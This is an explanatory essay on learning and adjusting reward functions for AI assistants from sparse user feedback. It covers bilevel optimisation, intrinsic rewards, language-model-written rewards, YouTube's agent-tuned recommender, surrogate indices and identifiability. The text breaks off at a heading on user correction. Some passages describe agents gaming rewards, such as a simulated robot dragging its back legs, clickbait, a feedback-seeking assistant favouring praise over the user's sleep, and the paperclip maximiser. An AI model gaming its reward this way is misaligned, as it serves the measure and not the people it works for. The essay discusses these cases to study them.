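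The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a reward suited to that goal. It might combine heart rate, sleep duration and step count for the fitness goal, or return the user's exam results for "help me learn Spanish". The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and further training on these reports improves how the network selects and combines these signals.

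An assistant that receives three measurements a day would collect more than 1,000 in a year, but only 12 satisfaction scores if the user gives one a month. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

The simplest network of this kind is a weighted sum. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the day's steps, sleep and heart rate, converted to a common scale on which higher is better. The reward is

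r_w = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ = Σ wᵢxᵢ.

At the lower level, the agent treats the weights w as fixed and looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

π*(w) = argmax_π E_π[Σₜ γᵗ r_w(t)],

where "argmax" means the choice that makes the following expression largest. The upper level looks for the weights that lead to the best feedback:

w* = argmax_w F(π*(w)),

where F is the average feedback that the user gives on the assistant's behaviour. The user never sees the weights, which affect F only through the policy that the agent learns from them. Han and colleagues used a single level instead, adding predicted hearts to the chatbot's reward with a weight that the researchers chose.

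Silver and Sutton sketch this in a few paragraphs as one possible approach, without an equation, an update rule or an experiment. They don't explain how the network would turn a sentence about fitness into its first set of weights. They also leave open how often the user would give feedback, how long the agent would learn before the reward changed, and whether users would share a network. They don't specify what the user rates, although a score for this morning's message and a score for the past three months could push the weights in opposite directions.

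Language models partly answer the question of where the first reward comes from. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), a user describes an objective or gives a few examples, and a language model judges whether each of the agent's attempts meets it. In a pilot study, ten users rated the resulting agent as better aligned with their objective than an agent trained for a different one. This is a weak test, but it shows that the descriptions made a difference.

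### Feedback as the only true reward

Silver and Sutton give another reading of the same scheme in a footnote. Human feedback could be the agent's only real reward, and the weighted sum of signals could be an intrinsic reward that the agent builds to help itself earn good feedback.

The formulas are the same under both readings, but the measurements have a different role. In the main text, the agent pursues signals such as sleep and heart rate, and feedback corrects the way it combines them. In the footnote, the agent pursues feedback, and sleep matters only because a rested user gives higher scores. If praise raised those scores more cheaply than sleep did, an agent built on the footnote's reading would have no reason to prefer sleep. (Whether users' corrections can keep such an agent on target is a question in itself.)

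The footnote also makes it less clear why the agent needs the measurements at all, since it could try to learn directly from feedback. In practice, it needs them because 12 scores a year are too few to learn from. Researchers had studied a more general version of this explanation for over a decade.

### Where rewards come from

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from evolution. Natural selection depends on reproductive success, yet animals pursue food, water and play. The paper defines an optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learning agent the highest expected evolutionary fitness:

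r* = argmax_r E[F(h)],

where h is the history of the agent's whole life under reward r, and F(h) is its fitness over that life. Fitness takes the place of user feedback at the upper level.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on a simulated animal that lived for 75,000 time steps on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step without hunger added 1 to the animal's fitness. Drinking added nothing, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty. A reward given only for not being hungry did very poorly. The best reward function gave a hungry animal −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Only a narrow range of penalties did better than ignoring thirst. When the penalty was too large, the animals avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

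In another experiment, the food was inside boxes and appeared only in the second half of the animal's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded the animal for opening boxes from the start, so it already knew how to open them when the food arrived. Similarly, a fitness assistant could learn something useful from a well-chosen reward for sleep or steps during the months before its user can judge the results.

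These rewards helped because the agents were limited. An agent that could explore thoroughly and plan far enough ahead would discover the value of water without a separate reward for it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis built on this idea in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replacing the exhaustive search with gradient ascent. Their reward was a weighted sum of features, like r_w, and their agent chose actions by planning a few steps ahead with a model of its world. Because planning is a calculation with known steps, they could work out how a small change in each weight would change the agent's choices. The agent adjusted the weights during a single lifetime, in the direction that raised its designer's reward. In a simulation of a bird hunting for worms, these adjustments helped when the bird couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach the food efficiently.

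Most modern agents learn a policy instead of planning in this way. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the method to them. Let θ be the policy's parameters and η the parameters of the intrinsic reward. One learning step, using the game score plus the intrinsic reward, moves θ to θ′. The chain rule then gives the effect of the intrinsic reward on the expected score J:

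∇_η J = ∇_θ′ J · ∇_η θ′.

The first factor is how the new policy affects the score, and the second is how the intrinsic reward affects the new policy. The method uses the same episode of play for both factors, correcting for the change in policy, so the agent doesn't have to play again. It improved results on most of the video games and simulated robots tested.

The calculation covers only the next learning step, but a user's satisfaction depends on what the assistant has learned over weeks of small steps. User feedback also arrives far less often than the game score, which was available throughout runs of 50 million time steps.

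### One cycle with three weights

Suppose the weights start at 0.6 for steps, 0.2 for sleep and 0.2 for heart rate (all figures in this example are invented). Over four weeks, the assistant learns that suggesting late runs earns the most reward. Its user's daily steps rise from 6,000 to 9,000, but their sleep falls from seven hours to six, and their satisfaction falls from 7 out of 10 to 5.

A single low score doesn't show which weight is wrong. One way to find out is to try each weight 0.1 higher and 0.1 lower, and give the assistant four weeks to learn under each setting.

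| Weight | Satisfaction at +0.1 | Satisfaction at −0.1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4.7 | 5.3 | −3 |
| Sleep | 5.8 | 4.2 | +8 |
| Heart rate | 5.1 | 4.9 | +1 |

The slope is the difference between the two scores divided by 0.2, the difference between the two weights. The three slopes form a two-sided estimate of the gradient, the direction in which satisfaction rises fastest. Moving each weight by 0.02 times its slope gives 0.54 for steps, 0.36 for sleep and 0.22 for heart rate. Under these weights, late runs lower the reward through lost sleep more than they raise it through extra steps, so the assistant learns to suggest lunchtime runs. The user now sleeps for six and three-quarter hours, and their satisfaction rises to 6.5.

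Testing three weights at two settings each, with four weeks per setting, takes 24 weeks, and then checking whether the new weights are better takes another four. For half of those 24 weeks, the assistant suits the user even less than the original did. If the test starts in January, the last settings are tested in June, when better weather may improve the results whatever the weights are.

The scores would also be noisy. If a four-week score varies by a standard deviation of 1 point for unrelated reasons, each slope has a standard error of √2 × 1/0.2, or about 7, so the slope of 8 for sleep is barely distinguishable from zero. Reducing the standard error to 2 would take 12 or 13 repetitions of the whole test, or nearly six years.

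### Calculating the gradient

It would be much quicker to calculate the slopes than to test every weight on the user. The chain rule splits the upper gradient into two factors:

dF/dw = (dF/dπ) · (dπ*/dw).

The first factor is how feedback changes with the assistant's behaviour. The second is how the final result of a whole course of learning would have differed if the weights had been slightly different. If J(w, π) is the expected return at the lower level, calculus gives

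dπ*/dw = −(∇²_ππ J)⁻¹ ∇²_πw J.

The formula requires the inverse of the Hessian ∇²_ππ J, the matrix of second derivatives of the return with respect to each pair of policy parameters. For a policy with a million parameters, this matrix has a trillion entries, which is too many to estimate in practice from an agent's experience.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the Hessian by training two policies. One maximises J, the return under the present weights. The other maximises J + κF, where κ is a small number, so it gives up a little return in exchange for better feedback. For a weighted sum of signals, their estimate of the slope for weight i comes down to

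(Xᵢ(π_κ) − Xᵢ(π*)) / κ,

where Xᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total of signal i under policy π, and π_κ is the policy that also considers feedback. So if π_κ gets the user more sleep and fewer steps than π* does, the weight on sleep should rise and the weight on steps should fall.

A small example shows that the estimate works. Let p be the share of the user's runs that are late in the evening, and let the return be J = wp − p²/2, so the agent's best p is w. Let the user's feedback be F = −(p − 0.3)², which is highest when 30% of the runs are late. At w = 0.8, the true slope of F is −2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = −1. With κ = 0.1, the second policy has p = 0.717, and the estimate is (0.717 − 0.8)/0.1, or about −0.83. With κ = 0.01, the estimate is −0.98.

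The method needs only two policies, however many weights there are, whereas the two-sided test needs two settings for each weight. It updates the policies and weights together, changing the weights most slowly, without waiting for either policy to finish learning. Zeng and colleagues prove that the weights approach a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best point overall. The guarantee is weak because the bound on the squared slope shrinks only in proportion to k^(−1/10) after k steps, so reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many steps. Learning can be much faster in practice.

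The tests used a 10 × 10 grid, where the upper level chose a goal for the agent to reach, and a small language model that learned to write cheerful tweets. A program that scores the sentiment of a text replaced human raters. The method did better than both standard RLHF and a simpler approach that alternated between updating the reward and the policy without accounting for how the policy would respond to a change in the reward. In the fitness scheme, that simpler approach couldn't update the weights, because they affect the user's feedback only through the policy.

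The method still requires feedback on what the second policy does. A sentiment program can score thousands of tweets in a few seconds, but one user can't follow two training plans at once or rate a month of training before the month is over.

### Ways to shorten the cycle

Even without the two-policy method, the designer can cut the 24 weeks to 16 by holding one weight fixed and testing only the other two. This works because doubling all three weights doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged. Simultaneous perturbation takes only eight weeks. It changes all the weights at once in random directions and compares the result with the result of the opposite change, but the changes in the other weights add noise to each slope estimate.

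The assistant can also reuse its measurements when the weights change, because the effect of a late run on sleep doesn't depend on sleep's weight in the reward. An assistant with a good model of its user could therefore work out the best plan for new weights in seconds, much as Sorg and colleagues' planning agents did. The user would still have to follow the plan long enough to form an opinion of it.

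Another option is to continue training the current policy each time the reward changes, instead of starting again. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using DERL, the method they introduced in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*. In DERL, a small language model proposes formulas that combine a few simple checks, such as whether the task succeeded and how well the early, middle and late steps went. DERL trains a different policy with each formula and uses that policy's success rate on separate tasks as the reward for the proposal. This makes formulas that did better than others in the same batch more likely, without calculating a gradient through the policy's training.

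One version of DERL started every policy from the same base model and searched for 16 rounds on simulated household tasks. The other carried the best policy forward and fitted ten rounds into an ordinary training budget. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the first version succeeded 65.0% of the time and the second 76.4%, compared with 29.7% for a reward for success alone and 30.5% for a plain average of the checks. On a set of mathematics problems, averaging the checks lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 54.9%, while DERL's formulas raised it to between 60% and 61%. So extra signals can do harm if nobody adjusts their weights, and adjusting the weights before learning has finished can work well. But DERL had a clear measure of success to guide it, and its tasks didn't involve a person's changing mood.

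Pooling users saves the most time. If 600 people each try one of the six settings, the test takes four weeks. If satisfaction varies between people with a standard deviation of 2 points, then with 100 people per setting the standard error of each slope is about 1.4, so a slope of 8 is easy to distinguish from zero. However, this finds the best direction for the average user, and the proposal was meant to fit the reward to each person. Partial pooling might again be a reasonable compromise.

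Developers could test thousands of settings overnight on simulated users if these behaved enough like real ones. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) examined this with data from studies of digital health coaching. In one of the studies, the language model Llama-3.3-70B generated samples of user behaviour. Rewards estimated from these samples were more accurate than assuming the average reward for everyone, but less accurate than estimates from a subset of the real data. The results varied a lot between studies. Almost all the language models did better than simple baselines in one study, but only one model did in another.

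Simulated users can also drift out of character, reveal information too early or change what they want from one conversation to the next (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *EAU*). Their satisfaction is only a forecast, like the simulated outcomes in the television shop.

### Experiments that come close

Silver and Sutton propose using one person's satisfaction to adjust a reward built from that person's own measurements. Several experiments have tested parts of this scheme, but none seems to have tested all of it.

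*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used real human feedback at the upper level. The language model GPT-4 wrote reward functions for a simulated car as short programs that used measured quantities such as the car's speed. Each program trained a separate driving policy. People then watched pairs of 30- to 40-second video clips, chose the driving they preferred, and ticked boxes for what was good or needed improvement. A chess-style rating system turned their choices into scores. GPT-4 used the ticked feedback to change or combine the higher-scoring programs, and the cycle repeated. The resulting policies did better than those from earlier automated methods, and the approach also worked for a simulated humanoid and a robotic hand.

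This is strong evidence that people can improve a reward function by judging the behaviour it produces, without seeing the formula. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a system called Text2Reward that lets non-experts give similar feedback in words. They watch a trained policy and describe what is wrong with it, and a language model rewrites the reward. But the people in REvolve were evaluators rather than passengers. They could see everything they needed to judge in under a minute, and each new policy could train in a simulator without inconveniencing anyone.

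Other recent systems don't use real people in the upper level. *R^2E* (2026) searches for reward functions for simulated robots, scores each one by how well a robot trained with it performs its task, and repeatedly replaces the worst. Cai and colleagues had a coding agent supervise the training of assistants that talk to simulated users. The agent revised the rewards during training and improved overall scores by about 15% over the best earlier method. It could also rewrite the simulated users when their behaviour hindered learning.

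The largest live test is on YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube's choice of videos as a two-level problem. At the lower level, a ranking model learns to maximise a reward based on what viewers do during a session. At the upper level, agents built on Google's Gemini models change the reward, along with other parts of the system, to improve measures that take days or weeks to change. They have about 100 signals and combinations of signals to consider, including watch time, survey answers and whether people come back. One agent analyses past data and proposes changes, and another chooses which of them to try on real viewers. Both work from a record of earlier experiments rather than calculating a gradient.

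The agents added a signal to the reward for whether a viewer was actively engaging with the site. In a live comparison, the new reward raised one measure for all of YouTube by 0.05% and another for the part of the site under test by 0.17%. The agents also retuned four numbers in the reward within two weeks, which raised the same measures by 0.05% and 0.21%. Engineers had spent several months looking for settings that improved both. The gains are small, but their confidence intervals exclude zero.

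YouTube could run the upper level this quickly because it could pool feedback from an enormous number of viewers. Wang and colleagues say the aim is long-term user satisfaction, but they judged the changes by what they call north star business metrics and don't name the two measures they report. A viewer who watches more may be more satisfied or may just find it harder to stop. The ranking model also used one reward formula for everyone, so a viewer who wanted to spend less time on YouTube had no way to change what the model was rewarded for.

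## What data can reveal about which measurements matter

YouTube's agents had about 100 signals and combinations to choose from, and a fitness assistant connected to a watch, a phone and a calendar could easily have as many. The two-level scheme relies on a person's feedback to show which of these serve the goal. Feedback can do that only if the signals vary in the right ways, so even a year of accurate records may not be enough.

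### Signals that rise together

Suppose a user walks more in the same weeks that they go to the gym more. Let x be their steps and g their gym visits, both in standard deviations from the user's average, and suppose their satisfaction is

y = ax + bg + other influences.

If x and g are equal every week, this reduces to y = (a + b)x + other influences. Records can show that a + b is 2, but not what a and b are separately. The values could be a = 2 and b = 0, a = 0 and b = 2, or even a = 5 and b = −3, which would mean that the user loves the walk to the gym but dislikes the gym. All three predict satisfaction equally well while the habit lasts, but they imply different advice.

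The assistant can find out by suggesting extra walks in some weeks and leaving the gym visits alone. If steps rise by one standard deviation and satisfaction rises by 2 points, then a is 2 and the gym adds nothing. Without such a test, records can still separate the two signals in principle if their correlation is 0.95 instead of 1. But the variance of each estimate is then 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about ten, times what it would be for unrelated signals, so the assistant would need about ten times as many reports for the same precision.

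A cause that nobody recorded is harder to deal with. Suppose that in quiet weeks at work the user walks 2,000 more steps a day and feels 2 points more satisfied, but the steps themselves don't affect satisfaction. The records will show a 1-point rise in satisfaction for every 1,000 steps. An assistant that learns from them will predict a 2-point gain if it persuades the user to walk 2,000 extra steps a day in a busy week, but the user's satisfaction won't change. More records of the same kind would only increase the assistant's confidence in the wrong prediction. Randomising the suggestions, as HeartSteps did, would show that the extra steps don't help.

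Online companies face the same problem with far more data. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts expected ordinary records to mislead, because people who are active this week tend to be active months later for reasons such as having more free time. They cite a comparison of a 21-month advertising experiment at the radio service Pandora with estimates from ordinary records. The estimates were often biased even after elaborate statistical adjustments, and some had the wrong sign.

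### A hundred signals and 52 reports

Now suppose the assistant has 100 candidate signals and the user reports their satisfaction once a week. A year of reports gives 52 equations with 100 unknown weights. Even if the reports are exact, there are at least 48 independent ways to change the weights without changing any of the 52 predictions. A second year would bring the total to 104 equations, which is barely enough if the reports are exact, and noisy reports would require many more.

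The problem looks different if only three of the signals matter. The number of possible sets is

(100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700,

and picking one of them takes log₂ 161,700, or about 17.3 bits of information. A rating from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, so six perfect reports might be enough to name the set.

Real reports carry much less. If the noise follows a bell curve, a report carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S) bits about the signals, where S is the variation in satisfaction that the signals explain divided by the variation they don't. If the three signals explain half the variation, S is 1 and each report carries at most half a bit, so the assistant needs at least 35 reports. If they explain a fifth, S is 0.25 and it needs at least 108, which would take more than two years. Practical methods need more reports than this, and the assistant must also estimate the three weights.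 Meanwhile, about five of every 100 useless signals will correlate with satisfaction strongly enough to pass the usual 5% test.

Suppose someone who knows about fitness cuts the list to ten plausible signals before the assistant starts. That leaves only 120 possible sets of three, and identifying the right one takes 6.9 bits. The minimum number of reports falls from 35 to 14 in the first case and from 108 to 43 in the second. Knowing that only three signals matter was already a lot of prior knowledge, and the shortlist adds more. But if the shortlist omits a signal that matters, the assistant can't recover it from any number of reports.

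### Rewards written by language models

A language model is an obvious source of such a shortlist, since its training text includes a great deal about fitness. In Eureka (2023), a language model wrote reward functions as short programs, the system trained a simulated robot with each, and the model used the training statistics to write better ones. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) places Eureka in the tradition that Singh, Lewis and Barto began, in which a designer searches for a reward and judges each candidate by the behaviour it produces.

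The method assumes that the model has learned from text which quantities matter, and that the process for choosing among its proposals follows the user's goal. The first assumption is plausible for fitness in general, since a model will suggest measuring heart rate and not hair length. But its suggestions won't account for a particular user's bad knee unless someone provides that information.

The second assumption is harder to satisfy, as recent work on robots shows. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that should trot but can earn a high reward for moving forward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the back ones. The system trains a robot with each proposed reward, and a second model then watches videos of the robot and describes what is wrong. Language models in three roles (one proposes a change, one criticises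 it and one decides) choose which earlier reward to revise and how. The system keeps every attempt, including failures, so it can return to an old reward when a revision makes things worse.

Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five earlier methods on seven simulated tasks. A video model rated how well each robot's movement matched the request, and ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, against 3.56 for the best earlier method. Eureka, one of the earlier methods, nearly matched ROOT on trotting, but on cantering its robot scored 0.8% on a physical measure of the gait, while ROOT's scored 70.5%. Other methods did better than ROOT on the physical measures of both gaits for a simulated ant.

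People favored ROOT's robots less strongly, preferring them in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons. ROOT is meant to reduce the difference between what the robot does and what the user wanted, but its search never measures that difference directly. The search uses the video model's descriptions instead, so the video model's high final ratings are weaker evidence than people's preferences.

The form of a reward also limits which preferences it can capture. In *RDA* (2026), a model splits an instruction into subtasks and writes the reward as a weighted sum with one part for each. Qian and colleagues point out that a reward based only on the present situation and action can't fully capture preferences about the order of subtasks. A user who wants to stretch before running, for instance, needs a reward that depends on what they did last. Their system therefore writes one reward for choosing the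 next subtask and another for carrying it out.

All of this takes a lot of trial and error. Each of ROOT's candidates needed at least 20 million simulated steps of training, and *RF-Agent* (2026), which also searches through rewards that a language model writes, names repeated training as its main limitation. A fitness assistant couldn't run such a search on its user, but it could take the language model's first few proposals and use the user's reports to choose between them.

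### Inferring a reward from choices

People also reveal what they want by what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a person's behaviour, and to do so it has to assume a rule that connects the two. In the common version that Yu and colleagues describe, the probability of a course of action is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward. If swimming is worth 2 to the user and the gym is worth 1, they will choose swimming e²/(e² + e), or 73%, of the time. An assistant that sees them choose swimming 73% of the time can infer that it is worth 1 more to them than the gym.

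Even when the rule is right, more than one reward can fit the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as a function f that turns a reward R into observations f(R). If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂, so the reward is only partially identifiable.

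Sometimes this does no harm. For example, we can assign each state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward for every move from s to s′. Over an endless sequence of moves, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect this amount, so the best policy stays the same, and an assistant that learned the altered reward would give the same advice.

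Other ambiguities matter only when circumstances change. Suppose a user runs every day in a town where it rains half the time. Staying at home would be worth 0.5. A run might be worth 2 when it is dry and 0 when it rains, or 1 in any weather. Runs average 1 in both cases, so the user's behaviour is the same. If the user moves to a town where it always rains, staying at home is better under the first reward, but running is still better under the second. An assistant that had watched ten years of daily runs in the old town could not tell which reward was right, but it could find out by asking whether the user likes running in the rain.

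Asking people to compare options also leaves some features of a reward undetermined. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) analyses the usual model, in which people prefer the stretch of behaviour with the higher total reward. Suppose two rewards differ only in that one gives −0.5 for each day of a training programme and the other gives +0.5. People who compare one week of the programme with another will give the same answers under both, because switching from the first reward to the second adds 7 points to each week. But the user would maximise the first reward by finishing the programme as soon as possible, and the second by never stopping. If people compare only single days, their answers also contain no information about the discount factor γ, which determines how much the future counts.

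The assumed rule can also be wrong. Suppose a user plans to go to the gym every Monday and never goes. They may not want to go, or they may want to and fail. Both explanations predict the same missed visits, but the assistant should suggest a different kind of exercise in the first case and send a reminder in the second. To choose between them, it needs an assumption about how this person makes mistakes, which it can't get from their behaviour alone. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a theorem that behaviour can't be uniquely divided into a goal and a way of pursuing it, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

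### Predicting a distant outcome from early measurements

Economists have a method for the closely related problem of judging a policy now by an outcome that will take years to appear. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into a prediction of the later outcome. The method uses data from an experiment that recorded only the early measurements, and data on people outside the experiment for whom researchers have both the early measurements and the outcome.

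Suppose the fitness goal is to climb more flights of stairs a year from now. In records of other people, each beat by which resting heart rate falls in three months goes with 0.5 more flights after a year, and each extra hour of sleep goes with 1 more. An experiment finds that a new training plan lowers heart rate by 2 beats and adds half an hour of sleep. The predicted effect is

2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 flights.

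The weights come from data about the outcome, so nobody has to guess how to weigh heart rate against hours of sleep. An agent could use the index as its reward and learn in three months instead of a year.

The method rests on three assumptions. The first is that the experiment compares like with like, which randomisation ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the outcome only in ways that the early measurements capture. The heart drugs in CAST broke this condition. Surrogacy also rules out any hidden factor that influences both the measurements and the outcome. With the weights above, the method would wrongly predict 5 extra flights for people whose heart rate fell by 10 beats because they took beta blockers. The third, comparability, is that the early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in both groups of people. Athey and colleagues prove that the two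 sets of data can't test these assumptions together, because neither set includes both the treatment and the outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on an old experiment whose long-term result was already known. In the 1980s, a job programme in Riverside, California, offered 4,405 welfare recipients help with finding work and gave none to a control group of 1,040. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues used data on 13,725 people from three other parts of California to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment. They then estimated the nine-year effect in Riverside using only the early results from there.

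| Early data used | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With 18 months of data, the index was close to the true long-term effect, while assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate almost double the true one. The index was far too low when it used only three months of data, and only the long-term results that had been held back show that 18 months was enough. Without the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data are compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that researchers evaluating a new job programme would know which early measurements to trust.

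Other tests have gone reasonably well, with some warnings. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated the exercise on nine trials in developing countries that measured outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early measurements missed some of the ways treatment affected the outcome. The researchers didn't find that the error depended on how accurately the early measurements predicted the outcome. Nine trials may be too few to show a link, but the result fits the example of the steps and the gym, where three sets of weights predicted equally well and only one could be right.

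In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared conclusions from 14 days and 63 days of data in past Netflix experiments. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results, the 14-day data identified only 79% by one count and 65% by another. Much of the agreement must therefore have come from changes that had no clear effect at either date. Netflix's index was also very simple, since it used early values of the same quantity the company wanted to predict.

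The weights in the Riverside index came from records. Sigerson and colleagues say past experiments are a better source, but that using them requires at least as many long-term experiments as the index has signals. An index of 100 signals would need at least 100 experiments, each lasting months, and few companies have that many. Past experiments can also mislead when their effects are small. If chance puts slightly keener users in one group, both the early signal and the later outcome will be higher there, so the two will seem linked across experiments even when none of the changes did anything. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting the users in each experiment in half and comparing the early signal in one half with the outcome in the other.

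*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which compared policies for targeting customers, is the test closest to training an agent. A policy that aimed directly at revenue in the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing practice. An index built from early data gave almost the same estimate of the effect on revenue as waiting 18 months. A policy based on the index performed similarly to one based on actual 18-month revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues note that this last comparison had little power to detect a difference.

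### How YouTube's agents searched for a reward

YouTube's system combines a language model's general knowledge with records and live experiments. Wang and colleagues gave the job of redesigning the reward to an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which worked in a cycle:

1. It queried the logs of what viewers had done and looked for patterns. One example is that videos people share also get more watch time.
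2. It used the patterns to write a change to the reward formula, and the system trained a new ranking model with it.
3. It scored the new model by how well its predictions matched some desirable behaviour, such as watching a video for a long time.
4. The second agent chose the best few candidates for live tests and stopped tests that looked unpromising.

The third step needed a separate score because the model's training error is useless for comparing rewards. Clicks alone are easier to predict than clicks combined with satisfaction, so a model that predicted only clicks would have lower error without serving viewers better.

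One of the agents' two successful changes to the reward multiplied the existing formula by a factor for active engagement, so a low factor reduced the credit for everything else. Wang and colleagues don't publish the details of the formula. For the other change, the agents found new values for four numbers in the reward through live tests, without preliminary scoring.

| Change to the reward | Measure for all of YouTube (95% interval) | Measure for the part under test (95% interval) |
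|---|---|---|
| Active-engagement factor | +0.05% (0.02% to 0.08%) | +0.17% (0.13% to 0.22%) |
| Four retuned numbers | +0.05% (0.01% to 0.08%) | +0.21% (0.13% to 0.29%) |

The gains in the part under test are five to seven times their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be luck. The gains for the whole site are only about three times their standard errors, which would be convincing in a single planned test. But Wang and colleagues don't say how many rewards the agents tried on live viewers, and the best of several hundred useless changes could look almost as good by chance.

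People at YouTube set the final criterion by choosing which online measures both agents should increase and ranking them by importance. The second agent also had limits on how far certain other measures could rise. Engineers supplied the initial research idea and reviewed the live results. The agents searched for a reward that would raise the chosen measures, but they didn't work out what satisfaction consists of or check that the measures track it. Wang and colleagues accept that recommendation systems have no clear test for user satisfaction, and they report no survey of whether viewers were more satisfied after the change.

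The live tests also don't show why the new reward worked. People may share videos that they would have watched to the end anyway, in which case rewarding shares would do nothing for watch time. A live test protects against adopting a useless reward like that, because it measures what happens when the reward changes. But it tests the whole formula at once, so it can't show whether active engagement itself matters to viewers or just goes along with something else that does.

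It is also unclear how much the language model's general knowledge contributed. Wang and colleagues tested this only on a different task, choosing settings for the training algorithm. Agents with no record of earlier trials did much worse than agents with the full record, and a smaller model did worse than a larger one. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the reward-writing agent with, say, a random search through the same signals.

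The agents avoided the counting problem because they needed only a reward that did better than the current one, so they didn't have to estimate 100 weights. A live test with a huge number of viewers can show whether a candidate reward does better, one candidate at a time. A fitness assistant could also keep its current weights and test whether one change helps. With a single user, though, each test would still take many weeks, and the assistant could end up with a reward that is better than the old one but far from the best.

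### What the records leave out

Some goals depend on things that no sensor records. Suppose a user rates weeks with evening runs at 8 and weeks with morning runs at 6 because a friend joins the evening runs. The assistant has no signal for company, so it learns to reward evening runs. Randomising the time of day would confirm that evening runs make this user happier, but it wouldn't show that the effect depends on the friend. If the friend moves away, the assistant will go on recommending evening runs.

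Adding more signals reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores miss. Adding a language test to a mathematics test would improve the prediction but wouldn't measure those skills. A designer can't tell from the fit alone that a signal is missing, because the fit assigns some of the missing signal's weight to the signals that are present, as it did with company and evening runs.

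A learned link can also fail because the agent acts on it, which is another case of Goodhart's law. Athey and colleagues describe an online shop that runs informative advertisements and learns that people who click on them tend to buy. If the shop then chooses advertisements by their clicks, it will favour clickbait, which attracts people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website would probably reduce the error. In a similar example from Sigerson and colleagues, a company finds that people who are active after 7 days are often still active after 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on the seventh day goes up, but it no longer predicts activity after 60 days as it did before.

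Long-term experiments at YouTube have shown that early signals can be misleading. When the company lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. An agent that judged the change after three weeks would have undone it. Most of the workshop's experts thought effects rarely changed direction like this, but changes to content quality were one of the few areas where they expected it.

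However, their experience may not carry over to a learning agent. Companies usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very large in either direction, so the long-term experiments mostly test mild changes. An agent that searches hard for a high reward will tend to find unusual actions, for which there is little or no long-term evidence. Sigerson and colleagues add that an index learned from one kind of change, such as notifications, can be very misleading for another, such as ranking, and that even an index for notifications goes out of date as the notifications change. An agent that relies on a learned link therefore has to keep testing it by varying its actions at random and, at least sometimes, waiting for the outcome that the early signal is supposed to predict.

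## Whether users' corrections can keep the reward on target

A learned reward can start to go wrong once an agent acts on it, so someone has to keep correcting it. Silver and Sutton count the ability to make these corrections as a safety benefit of their proposal. Their example is an agent that maximises paperclip production, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used to show how a harmless goal could lead to disaster. With a fixed reward, the agent might use up all the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton argue that if signs of human concern could change the reward, they could do so before that happened.

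They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. They say "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment" and accept that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. They also say that an agent could notice when it is causing distress and change its behaviour. But an agent that notices distress has a reason to change only if the distress lowers its reward or leads to a new reward function.

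### What correction requires

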